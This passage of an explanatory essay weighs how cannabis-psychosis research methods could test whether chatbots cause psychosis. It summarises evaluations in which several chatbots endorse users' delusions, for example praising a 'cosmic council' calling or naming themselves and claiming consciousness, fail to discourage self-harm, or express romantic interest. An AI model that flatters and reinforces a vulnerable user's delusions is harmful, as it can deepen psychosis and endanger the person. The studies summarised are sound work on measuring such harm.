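Even if only people at elevated risk ever became psychotic, the ratio would be no more than 0.47 / 0.26, or 1.8. So a cohort study that found a ratio of 1.4 without measuring symptoms at the start would provide almost no evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. A ratio of 3 would need some other explanation, which could be the chatbots or a vulnerability that the questionnaire misses.

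### What a chatbot cohort should measure

A chatbot cohort could not simply copy the cannabis studies, because the suspected effect is much faster. McDonald and colleagues cite research in which an average of seven to eight years passed between first cannabis use and first psychotic symptoms. In the chatbot cases described earlier, delusions developed over days or weeks of intensive use. Discarding the first five years of cases to avoid the prodrome, as in the Swedish analysis, would remove the cases researchers wanted to study. Annual questionnaires like those in Pittsburgh would also miss most of what happened.

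A better plan would be to recruit people between about 16 and 25 who use chatbots only occasionally, and to ask about their symptoms and use every month. Some would become heavy users. The researchers could then check, as Osborne's group did for cannabis, whether symptoms were already increasing before the change or began to increase only afterwards. The start of heavy use would be much more informative than first use, since nearly everyone has already tried a chatbot.

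Researchers need to record with particular care when sleep loss begins. If someone stops sleeping and then turns to a chatbot at night, the sleeplessness may be an early sign of mania, and researchers should adjust for it. But if the chatbot keeps the person awake, the lost sleep is part of the chatbot's effect, and adjusting for it would hide the harm. A sleep tracker could show whether the sleep loss or the chatbot use came first. Researchers should record drug use just as regularly, because someone may take stimulants or psychedelics only days before their chatbot use increases, as the man in Shah and Morrin's report did.

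Using a chatbot to relieve loneliness is the closest counterpart to self-medication, so researchers should ask people why they use a chatbot as well as how lonely they are. Buck and Maheux found that symptoms correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with using it to automate tasks (0.15). People who use chatbots for hours a day because of their job would be a useful comparison group, since neither loneliness nor early symptoms led them to do so. If their symptoms also increased after they became heavy users, self-medication would be an unlikely explanation. If only the lonely users got worse, the cause could be their loneliness or their more personal conversations.

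The researchers should also record other absorbing activities, such as gaming and social media. If heavy gaming predicted delusions as strongly as heavy chatbot use did, a shared vulnerability or lost sleep would be a more likely explanation than anything the chatbot wrote. Data on stimulant use provided this kind of check in the Swedish study.

The outcome should include mania and brief psychoses. Zammit and colleagues found no clear link between cannabis and psychoses other than schizophrenia (1.1 after adjustment), but several of the best-described chatbot patients were manic. A study that counted only schizophrenia might miss the kind of illness that chatbots are most likely to trigger. Interviewers should assess delusions without knowing how much each person uses chatbots, so that they don't count a belief about AI as a symptom merely because the person is a heavy user.

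The required cohort size depends on the outcome and on how many people become heavy users. If 13% are heavy users, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, researchers would need about 140 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. The Californian cohort had roughly 240 first diagnoses of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year, mostly unspecified psychosis. At that rate, following 20,000 people for three years would provide enough cases. At the Danish rate for schizophrenia and related disorders, the same study would need almost 160,000 people. A smaller cohort could still measure changes in milder symptoms, which are far more common.

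Existing cohorts could provide some answers sooner. The children in Osborne's study were 9 or 10 when it began in 2016, so researchers recorded their psychotic symptoms years before ChatGPT existed. They are now reaching the ages at which psychosis often begins. If researchers asked them detailed questions about chatbot use, they could make a comparison like the one in Dunedin with more than ten times as many people. Kaiser Permanente could add a question about chatbot use to its teenage check-ups and collect thousands of cases within a few years, though researchers would learn little from a yes-or-no question when nearly everyone answers yes.

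Monthly records would still be too infrequent for the fastest cases. If a person's chatbot use and delusions both escalate within the same week, a questionnaire at the end of the month cannot show which came first, but the dated messages in their chat history might.

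## Dose and potency

Dose, like the order of events, can help show whether an exposure causes an illness. If cannabis causes psychosis, people who take more THC should fall ill more often than people who take less. This dose-response pattern supports causation because a confounder can produce it only if the confounder also increases with the dose. For example, growing up in a city might make people more likely both to try cannabis and to become psychotic. That could explain why users fall ill more often than non-users, but it would explain a dose-response pattern only if the heaviest users were also the most likely to come from cities.

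### How illness can produce a gradient

Early illness can easily be more common among people who use more cannabis. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 young adults, 1,000 already have early symptoms. Over the next few years, 10% of these 1,000 become psychotic, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,000. In this example, cannabis has no effect on anybody, but people with early symptoms tend to use more of it.

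| Cannabis use | With early symptoms | Without early symptoms | Become psychotic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5,800 | 49 of 6,000 (0.8%) | 1 |
| Weekly | 300 | 2,200 | 41 of 2,500 (1.6%) | 2.0 |
| Daily | 500 | 1,000 | 55 of 1,500 (3.7%) | 4.6 |

A researcher who didn't know about the early symptoms would see the risk double from one row to the next, and then more than double again. If they had measured the symptoms beforehand and looked at the two groups separately, they would find no gradient in either. An inherited vulnerability that leads people to use more cannabis would produce the same pattern, as Ksir and Hart argued.

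Studies often find that the risk of psychosis rises with cannabis use. Among the Swedish conscripts, the heaviest users had the highest risk. In 2016 Marconi and colleagues pooled ten studies of 66,816 people that had recorded how much cannabis people used. According to *The Maudsley environmental risk score for psychosis*, the heaviest users had 3.9 times the odds of psychosis of non-users (2.8 to 5.3).

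This is a crude odds ratio, which means it isn't adjusted for other differences between the groups. In the conscript study, adjusting for such differences cut the figure for the heaviest users from 6.7 to 3.1. The ten studies also varied more than chance would explain, and some counted psychotic symptoms as well as diagnoses. The pooled result makes it very likely that heavy users are ill more often than light users, but the invented table would produce the same result.

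### Strong and weak cannabis in Europe

*The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder* (Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues, 2019) reports a case-control study that measured the strength of the cannabis people used as well as how often they used it. A case-control study compares the past of people who are already ill with that of healthy people from the same area. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers looked for adults with a first episode of psychosis at ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil. The analysis covered 901 patients and 1,237 controls.

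Participants gave the local name of the cannabis they used. The researchers looked up the typical THC content of that type and classed it as high-potency if it was at least 10%. They did not mention cannabis in the recruitment material, to avoid influencing who took part and what they remembered.

| Pattern of use | Adjusted odds ratio for psychosis |
|---|---|
| More than once a week, but not daily | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |
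| Daily | 3.2 (2.2 to 4.1) |
| Low-potency, at any frequency | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.5) |
| High-potency, at any frequency | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.2) |
| Daily, low-potency | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.6) |
| Daily, high-potency | 4.8 (2.5 to 6.3) |

The comparison group includes occasional users in the first two rows and only people who had never used cannabis in the others. The odds ratio for daily use was 6.2 before the researchers adjusted for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs, which together accounted for more than half of the excess odds.

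People who used strong cannabis still had 1.5 times the odds of psychosis (1.1 to 2.6) after adjustment for daily use, so frequency did not fully explain the link with potency. By contrast, people who spent at least €20 a week on cannabis had 2.5 times the odds, but only 1.3 times after adjustment for frequency and potency.

Psychosis was also more common in places where more of the healthy controls used cannabis daily or used strong types. London had 45.7 new cases per 100,000 people per year and Bologna 21.0, and daily use was more than twice as common in London. The pattern had exceptions, such as Paris, which had more new cases than Amsterdam (46.1 compared with 37.9) even though only 21% of its controls had used strong cannabis, compared with 54% in Amsterdam. Because the cities are few and differ in many other ways, comparing them adds only a little to the evidence from comparing individuals.

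Di Forti and colleagues calculated that if strong cannabis is a cause, removing it would prevent 12% of first episodes of psychosis across the sites, 30% in London and 50% in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam figure is based on about 100 patients and 100 controls, and its confidence interval is 27% to 66%. These figures may overestimate how many episodes would be prevented, because some users would switch to weaker cannabis, and daily users of weak cannabis also had raised odds of psychosis.

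### The cut-off and the motive

The 10% cut-off is crude. One Dutch type of herbal cannabis reached 22% THC and one type of hashish 67%, but both fell into the same category as a product with 11%. The figures were averages for each type, and nobody tested what participants had smoked. Di Forti and colleagues think this made the effect of potency look smaller than it is, which is plausible because random errors in sorting people into two groups usually make the groups look more alike. The researchers also lacked reliable figures on cannabidiol outside England and the Netherlands, so a difference in cannabidiol might explain part of the effect they attributed to THC.

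A more serious objection concerns why people used strong cannabis. In *The association between reasons for first using cannabis, later pattern of use*, Spinazzola, Quattrone and colleagues (2023) examined why the same participants had first tried cannabis. Most patients and most controls said their friends were using it. But 20.1% of the patients who had used cannabis said they started "to feel better", compared with 5.8% of the controls. People who gave this reason were more likely to go on to use strong cannabis daily, and they had 2.6 times the odds of psychosis even after the researchers accounted for their pattern of use. Adjusting further for age at first use, IQ, gender and ethnic minority status reduced this to 1.7 times the odds (1.03 to 2.95).

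The motive is therefore a possible confounder of exactly the kind in the invented table. A rough calculation suggests how much it could explain. If 20% of daily users of strong cannabis had started in order to feel better, compared with 5% of lighter users, and the motive multiplied the risk by 2.6, then the heavy users' risk divided by the lighter users' would be:

(0.20 × 2.6 + 0.80) / (0.05 × 2.6 + 0.95) ≈ 1.2

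The two shares are guesses, but even much larger ones would leave most of an odds ratio of 4.8 unexplained. "To feel better" also included relief from physical pain. On average, participants had first used cannabis at least ten years before the psychosis, so few can have been treating a prodrome. Some patients may also have remembered a medical reason because they later needed to justify heavy use. But a single question about first use is a poor measure of why someone smokes strong cannabis every day ten years later.

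### Why potency can reveal more than frequency

How often people smoke depends largely on how they feel and live, so early symptoms could easily make someone smoke more. The strength of what they smoke depends partly on what local dealers sell. Skunk-like cannabis, with 14% THC on average, made up 94% of London's street market, while strong types had not yet reached Palermo. Two people who smoked daily for the same reasons, one in London and one in Palermo, would have taken very different amounts of THC. Early illness may explain why someone smokes daily, but it less obviously explains why daily users of strong cannabis have a higher risk of psychosis than daily users of weak cannabis.

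In the European study, the odds of psychosis for daily users of strong cannabis were about 2.2 times those for daily users of weak cannabis (4.8 / 2.2). This is the study's most informative comparison, but it is imprecise, as the two confidence intervals overlap.

Potency is weaker evidence of cause where users can choose it. The highest odds ratio for daily use of strong cannabis, more than nine, came from Amsterdam, where very strong products were on sale and almost half of the controls had never used a strong type. The products may have done more damage there, or the people most prone to psychosis may have picked the strongest ones. A high percentage of THC also doesn't necessarily mean a high dose, because people can put less of a strong product in a joint.

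### What counts as a dose of chatbot

For chatbots, the obvious measure of dose is hours of use or number of messages, which corresponds to how often someone smokes cannabis. It has the same weakness, because a person who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more.

The length of each conversation is a separate part of the dose. When a chatbot writes a reply, the model processes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues explain that models adapt to patterns in this text, so after a long exchange about a delusion, a model may mirror and extend it. The first version of ChatGPT could process about 3,000 words, which a long conversation soon exceeded. Some newer models can process several hundred thousand. Five hours in one conversation may therefore be a different exposure from five one-hour conversations.

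Many chatbots now also have a memory that carries personal details from one conversation to the next. A user who starts a new conversation in the morning may find that the chatbot still uses the special name it took on the night before. Researchers should record whether memory was on.

The closest counterpart of THC content is the share of a chatbot's replies that endorse a false belief. If a user receives 200 replies a day about a delusion, a chatbot that endorses it 60% of the time would give 120 endorsements, while one that endorses it 1% of the time would give two. These exposures would look the same in a study that recorded only hours of use.

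Unlike THC content, this share depends on what the user writes, so to compare models, researchers have to give each one the same messages from a deluded person, as several groups have done.

### Single messages

Elaine Shen and colleagues at Columbia University tested three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025 and published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. Their data page, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), describes 79 messages that a person with psychosis might write and 79 similar messages without psychotic content. They sent each message once to GPT-4o, GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users) and the free version. Two clinicians rated the replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them.

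In one message, the writer said a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity and asked what the priorities should be. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer, ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and listed priorities. The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version, and 8.5 times as high with GPT-5 Auto. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 and 9, apparently from separate analyses of each version.

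These ratios compare responses to two kinds of message, so the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately to psychotic delusions*, is easy to misread. It does not mean that the free version was 26 times as likely as the paid one to respond inappropriately. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that there was no statistically significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer.

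The ratings are also an imperfect measure of potency. A reply could be rated poorly for endorsing a delusion, but also for missing the urgency or not suggesting any help. A single message cannot show what happens after hours of conversation.

### Real conversations, replayed

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the share of endorsements. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. For each of the user's messages, the researchers gave each new model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

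| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm, in conversations about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 28.0% |

By this measure Grok 4.20 is about 50 times as potent as GPT-5.4, whereas the strongest hashish in the European study was less than seven times as strong as cannabis at the cut-off. The judge was only moderately reliable, agreeing with human raters about 78% of the time across behaviours, and it might favour replies from a related OpenAI model. So a difference between 9% and 12% means little, but such errors are unlikely to explain one between 1% and 62%.

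Newer models didn't always endorse delusions less often. Among OpenAI's models, endorsements rose from 18.5% with GPT-4 Turbo to 36.7% with GPT-4o, then fell to 1.2% with GPT-5.4. A model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, and GPT-5.4 expressed romantic interest in 21% of replies in the conversations chosen to test for it. If chatbots do harm by drawing people away from others, measuring endorsement alone would miss that harm, much as measuring THC alone misses cannabidiol.

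The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. That selection probably explains much of the gap between the original replies and GPT-4o's score when Moore and colleagues ran it again. But the original chatbots may also have used memory, hidden instructions or a different version of the model. If so, the test understates how badly the chatbots behaved with some users.

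### Simulated users

A drawback of replaying a log is that the user's next message stays the same whatever the new model replies. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having a language model play 30 fictional people, based on 40 published cases, in conversations with six chatbots. Each person became increasingly distressed over 16 turns and by the end was talking about self-harm or harming others. Every person had two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion.

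With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 (the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests) and Claude Haiku 4.5 each confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. When the simulated user was distressed but not deluded, the judge found such confirmation in fewer than 6% of each model's turns.

The paired design also showed a difference that a single score would hide. One of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help less often when the conversation involved a delusion. In the last four turns, it did so at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but in only 22% of those with one. The model could still recognize distress when asked to assess it. The researchers then had the weaker models assess the user before each reply. Assessing distress did not reduce how often the models confirmed delusions.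 They confirmed fewer when they assessed whether the user was deluded and then drafted advice on how to respond.

Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns in this test but endorsed them in 11.9% of replies in *DelusionEval*. The real conversations were chosen because they were difficult, and the two tests used different judges and scales. A chatbot's potency therefore has no single value, and researchers can compare models only within the same test.

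### Does a longer conversation make a model more potent?

Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length directly. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, one of them played "Lee", a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

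GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had high risk scores, which tended to rise as the conversation grew longer. Some of their replies added new material to the delusion, and others were aimed at keeping Lee safe but accepted his premise. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores and intervened more strongly after a long conversation. They sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies attributed to them, so that Lee would not feel betrayed by the change of direction.

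Moore and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in real logs. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. An extra 100 messages raised its delusion-related behaviours by about 4 percentage points. The two results may differ because Lee's conversation builds up to an unmistakable delusion, giving a cautious model increasing reason to step in, while earlier messages in a real log may be much more ambiguous. Nicholls and colleagues also used only one conversation, so their result might partly reflect that script. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly criticises the small number of models and the use of a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies.

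Conversation length and potency are related, so a researcher who multiplied a person's hours of use by a model's score on short conversations could badly misjudge the dose.

### What a potency score leaves out

All of these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the person reading it. Similarly, a laboratory can measure the THC in a bag of cannabis to the nearest percent without learning whether THC causes psychosis. Aquilina and colleagues say their own scores cannot show whether such replies would worsen a real psychosis.

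Studies with simulated users do not close this gap. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language increased much less over a conversation when the chatbot adjusted its replies to how much of it the user was currently using. This is promising for designers, but a language model playing a patient may follow the chatbot's lead more readily than a patient would, and it can't lose sleep or stop taking medication.

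Most of the tests also begin with someone who is already deluded or becoming so. They are therefore much more relevant to whether a chatbot might worsen a psychosis than to whether it could start one.

Risk may not rise steadily with the share of delusional statements a chatbot endorses. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, moderate flattery was more dangerous to warned users than extreme flattery, which they learned to ignore. If real users behave like that, a chatbot that endorses a third of delusional statements might do more harm than one that endorses nearly all of them. Human trials of sycophancy have so far been too short, and their participants too healthy, to establish how risk changes with the rate of endorsement.

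### Equal hours on different models

The European study's comparison between daily users of strong and weak cannabis is worth copying. Chatbot researchers would recruit people who spend the same number of hours on models with very different scores, then count new or worsening delusions in each group. If people who are becoming ill simply talk more, the risk should rise with hours equally on every model, but if endorsements do harm, it should rise faster on the models that endorse more.

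Equal risks with both kinds of model would count against the idea that sycophancy is the main problem. They would not prove that chatbots are harmless, because heavy use of any model might cause psychosis through lost sleep. At the Californian rate of about 240 new diagnoses per 100,000 young people per year, researchers would need to follow nearly 20,000 heavy users for a year, half on each kind of model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk.

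People choose their chatbots, much as buyers in Amsterdam choose their cannabis, which makes it difficult to compare the effects of different products. Money is one reason for their choices. Jutla told Dolan that ChatGPT has 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers, and Shen's group noted that people at risk of psychosis are more often poor. If the free version is also more sycophantic, poverty could produce a link between sycophancy and psychosis even if sycophancy doesn't cause psychosis. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people with similar incomes or comparing only free products.

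Beliefs are harder to deal with, because someone increasingly convinced that they have made a great discovery may leave a chatbot that disputes it for one that agrees. The most sycophantic model would then have the most deluded users even if its replies did no harm. Users can also raise a model's potency, as the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report did when she asked GPT-4o for "magical realism energy". Researchers would therefore need to record symptoms before people settled on a model, and to score a sample of each person's conversations as well as the model in general.

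A better comparison would use people who did not pick their chatbot. Some employers and universities provide only one, and a student is unlikely to choose a university for its chatbot. If two similar universities provided models with very different scores, their students would be using chatbots of different potency for reasons that had little to do with their mental health. But students could still use a more agreeable chatbot on their phones, so the researchers would have to ask about that.

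## Family and genetic studies

Evidence about the order of events and the dose cannot rule out an inherited predisposition to both cannabis use and psychosis. Researchers have therefore compared relatives, who share much of their predisposition, and more recently have studied people's genes directly.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Suppose only one of two brothers uses cannabis heavily, and only he develops schizophrenia. The brothers have the same parents, grew up in the same home and share about half of the genes that vary from person to person. These shared factors cannot by themselves explain why only one of them became ill.

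A single pair proves little, because brothers differ in many other ways. With hundreds of pairs, researchers can count the pairs in which only the user fell ill and the pairs in which only the non-user did. If cannabis had no effect, and users did not differ from their brothers in any other relevant way, the two counts would be about equal. Dividing the first count by the second gives the odds ratio.

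Giordano, Ohlsson and colleagues (2015), in *The association between cannabis abuse and subsequent schizophrenia*, made this comparison with Swedish national registers. They found 5,456 people first diagnosed with schizophrenia between 2000 and 2010, before age 50, and matched each with five people of the same age, sex and country of birth. They counted anyone with a medical diagnosis or criminal conviction involving cannabis as an abuser, so most of those counted were probably heavy users. Of the patients, 10.3% had such a record before their diagnosis, compared with 1.2% of the matched people. The researchers then compared relatives born within ten years of each other.

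| Comparison | Genes shared, on average | Odds ratio, any gap between cannabis record and diagnosis | At least 3 years | At least 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | – | 10.44 | 7.69 | 4.24 |
| First cousins | 12.5% | 9.40 | 7.19 | 4.05 |
| Half-siblings with the same father | 25% | 9.15 | 7.82 | 4.18 |
| Half-siblings with the same mother | 25% | 6.00 | 4.70 | 2.58 |
| Full siblings | 50% | 5.07 | 3.71 | 1.98 |
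| Identical twins (extrapolated) | 100% | 3.92 | 3.31 | 1.67 |

Fewer than five pairs of identical twins met the criteria, so the researchers estimated the last row from the trend in the others.

The odds ratio for full siblings was about half that for the general population, which suggests that much of the association comes from things that run in families. These include more than genes. Maternal and paternal half-siblings both share a quarter of their genes, but maternal half-siblings had spent most of their childhood together, while paternal half-siblings had rarely lived together. The odds ratio was considerably lower for maternal half-siblings, although both estimates are imprecise.

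Comparing relatives can make an association disappear. In the general population, people with a record of cannabis abuse had 2.98 times the odds of later depression or bipolar disorder. The estimated odds ratio was 1.63 among full siblings and 0.80 among identical twins. Family background could therefore explain all of that link, but not all of the link with schizophrenia.

The results for other drugs partly support Ksir and Hart's shared-vulnerability argument. In the general population, abuse of sedatives and of opiates predicted schizophrenia about as strongly as cannabis abuse did. Among full siblings, the odds ratio dropped from 12.74 to 3.34 for sedatives and from 9.04 to 1.49 for opiates, and the twin estimates for both were below 1. Apart from cannabis, only cocaine and other stimulants had a twin estimate above 1, at 1.9.

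An odds ratio above 1 among siblings does not prove causation. Full siblings share only half of their genes, so the cannabis user may also have inherited more of the risk. An experience only one sibling had, such as severe bullying, could have led to both the cannabis use and the schizophrenia. Giordano and colleagues concluded that cannabis abuse is a component cause of schizophrenia, but that family background accounts for roughly two-thirds of the association in the general population.

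### What the seven-year gap removed

Giordano and colleagues required a gap of several years in order to exclude people who had used cannabis during a prodrome. With a gap of at least seven years, the odds ratio for full siblings fell from 5.07 to 1.98. The published odds ratios and numbers of pairs imply the following counts:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Only the cannabis abuser fell ill | Only the other sibling fell ill |
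|---|---|---|---|
| None | 728 | about 608 | about 120 |
| Seven years | 346 | about 230 | about 116 |

The rule removed well over half of the pairs in which the abuser fell ill, but almost none of those in which the other sibling did, because a sibling without a cannabis record has no gap between record and illness to measure. The odds ratio would therefore have fallen even if no patient had used cannabis during a prodrome. A fairer rule would count an illness in either sibling only if it came at least seven years after the abuser's cannabis record.

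Giordano and colleagues acknowledge that a longer gap also excludes cases that cannabis caused, and that they cannot tell which gap gives the most accurate result. The estimate of 1.98 is probably too low for the association between siblings, and 5.07 is probably too high because it includes some people who were already becoming ill.

### A twin study that found less

Shakoor, Zavos and colleagues (2015), in *Psychotic experiences are linked to cannabis use in adolescents in the community*, studied 4,830 pairs of 16-year-old twins. Twin studies compare identical with fraternal pairs. If one twin's cannabis use predicts the other's psychotic experiences much better in identical pairs, shared genes are a likely reason. If it predicts them equally well in both, the twins' shared surroundings are the more likely reason.

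Shakoor and colleagues attributed the link between cannabis use and psychotic experiences to environmental risks that lead to both. This fits the half-sibling results, but they measured something much milder than Giordano's group did. A teenager who had tried cannabis once counted as a user, and the outcome was unusual experiences reported by the twins or their parents. Risks in a teenager's surroundings might explain this link without explaining why heavy users develop schizophrenia.

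The University of Oslo's *Association between cannabis use and psychosis* describes a heritability study with the opposite result. A model in which cannabis leads to psychosis fitted the data better than the alternatives. The study also found psychosis to be only slightly heritable, far below the usual estimates for schizophrenia, so its results may not apply to schizophrenia.

### How measurement error imitates confounding

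*Familial confounding or measurement error?* (Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, 2024) shows that measuring the exposure inaccurately can make an association smaller when siblings are compared, so the reduction is not necessarily due to family background.

Suppose that 70% of the variation in people's reported cannabis use reflects real differences and the other 30% is random error. Researchers would say that the measure has a reliability of 0.7. In a simple linear analysis of unrelated people, the error shrinks the estimated effect to 70% of its true size. Siblings tend to resemble each other in how much they use, so there is less real difference between them, but just as much error. If *r* is the reliability and *s* is the correlation between siblings' reported use, the share of the true effect that remains is:

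(*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, the measured effect is 0.3 / 0.6, or half, of its true size. A researcher would see the effect shrink from 70% to 50% of its true size and might attribute the drop to family background, even if it played no part.

Gustavson and colleagues simulated this situation in samples of 2,000 sibling pairs, with an exposure that caused the outcome. In about 90% of the samples, a standard test wrongly indicated familial confounding. When the reliability of the exposure measure and the correlation between siblings on it were both 0.6, the sibling comparison found no effect. Comparing identical twins is the best way to remove genetic confounding, but it is the most vulnerable to this error because the twins are so alike. With a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, only half of the true effect remains.

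Swedish registers surely miss many heavy cannabis users who never had treatment or a conviction. Some of the siblings Giordano and colleagues counted as unexposed were probably smoking as much as their exposed siblings, which would make the sibling odds ratio too low. Requiring two separate records of both cannabis abuse and schizophrenia gave odds ratios of 13.57 in the general population and 4.37 among full siblings, but it did not identify the users the registers had missed.

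Giordano and colleagues consider the steady decline from cousins to siblings convincing evidence of familial confounding. Measurement error would produce a similar decline, because relatives who grow up together probably use more similar amounts of cannabis. Both explanations can be true, and the study cannot show how much each contributed.

### Genes as a lottery

Mendelian randomisation uses genes as a substitute for random assignment, which avoids having to measure every confounder. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. If one version makes people slightly more likely to use cannabis, inheriting it is like being randomly assigned to a group that uses slightly more cannabis.

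In an invented example, 30% of people without a certain variant use cannabis, compared with 32% of those with it. If cannabis raises a person's risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 2%, the risk would be 1.30% among people without the variant and 1.32% among those with it. Dividing the difference in illness (0.02 percentage points) by the difference in use (2 percentage points) gives 0.01, or one percentage point of extra risk per user. The researcher never has to compare users with non-users. But the difference in illness is so small that the method needs tens of thousands of patients, and usually many variants at once.

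According to the review *Addiction Susceptibility*, the method depends on three assumptions:

1. The variants must be strongly associated with the exposure.
2. They must not be linked to anything that confounds the exposure and the illness.
3. They must affect the illness only through the exposure.

A variant that makes people take more risks could break the third rule, since it might lead both to cannabis use and to other drug use or head injuries that raise the risk of psychosis. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy. The lottery is also only truly fair within a family, because parents who carry a variant may pass it on and also provide a different home environment. Researchers can address this by comparing siblings' genes, but this requires even more people.

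Vaucher and colleagues (2018), in *Cannabis use and risk of schizophrenia*, used ten genetic variants that an earlier study of 32,330 people had linked to cannabis use. They compared how common these variants were in 34,241 people with schizophrenia and 45,604 without it. The genetic estimate was an odds ratio of 1.37 for users compared with non-users (1.09 to 1.67), close to the 1.43 from observational studies of people who had ever used cannabis. Adjusting for smoking changed the estimate only slightly, to 1.41, and they found no sign that the variants affected schizophrenia risk other than through cannabis use (pleiotropy).

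### Which direction is stronger?

Researchers can also test for causation in the opposite direction by checking whether people who carry genetic variants linked to schizophrenia use more cannabis. The review *Factors Moderating the Association between Cannabis Use and Psychosis Risk* describes two studies that tested both directions.

| Study | Cannabis use → psychosis | Liability to psychosis → cannabis use |
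|---|---|---|
| Gage and colleagues (2017) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) | 1.10 (1.05 to 1.14) |
| Pasman and colleagues (2018) | 1.10 (0.99 to 1.21) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.27) |

Both studies found stronger evidence that a liability to psychosis leads to cannabis use than for the reverse. This would fit self-medication, but most people who carry the variants never become psychotic. Something else about them, such as their personality, might lead them to use cannabis. Stronger evidence also may not mean a larger effect. Pasman's two confidence intervals overlap considerably, and geneticists had much better variants for schizophrenia than for cannabis use.

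The 2022 editorial *Cannabis and Psychosis* also objects that most of these studies asked only whether people had ever used cannabis. A genetic variant that makes someone likely to try cannabis may have little to do with daily use. Johnson and colleagues therefore studied cannabis use disorder in 2021. According to the editorial, one of their analyses found that genetic liability to the disorder increased the risk of schizophrenia, even after accounting for smoking and for ever having used cannabis. Another analysis found no significant causal effect. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the variants probably affect schizophrenia mainly through routes other than cannabis.

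With more data, the same group found evidence of effects in both directions. *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* (Johnson, Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) used genetic results from 42,281 people of European ancestry with cannabis use disorder and 67,390 with schizophrenia, and a method that allows for some shared genetic causes. Several other methods gave the same result, but a more conservative one did not support an effect in either direction. Many of the variants that raised the risk of both cannabis use disorder and smoking were also linked to risk-taking, poverty and less education, so the third assumption is doubtful.

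Underwood and Hall's 2026 commentary, also called *Cannabis and Psychosis*, describes a new study that again found effects in both directions, and a 2023 study in which cannabis use disorder had a larger effect on schizophrenia than schizophrenia had on cannabis use disorder. The results seem to depend on whether researchers study trying cannabis or having a serious problem with it. Similarly, symptoms in the cohort studies seemed to predict first use better than they predicted regular use.

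### Gillespie and Kendler's conclusion

Nathan Gillespie and Kenneth Kendler, who also worked on the Swedish study of relatives, reviewed the genetic evidence in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2020, before most of the larger studies of cannabis use disorder. Project CBD (2020), a pro-cannabis website, quotes their conclusion that "an appreciable proportion of the association" is not causal. They also wrote that claims about how changing levels of cannabis use affect schizophrenia risk are "very likely to be exaggerated and potentially substantially so". They left open the possibility that cannabis causes some of the association.

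The Swedish figures give an idea of how large the exaggeration might be. With 10.3% of patients having a record of cannabis abuse, the formula for the attributable fraction gives:

| Odds ratio used | Cases attributable to cannabis abuse |
|---|---|
| 10.44 (general population) | 9.3% |
| 3.92 (twin estimate, no minimum gap) | 7.7% |
| 1.67 (twin estimate, seven-year gap) | 4.1% |

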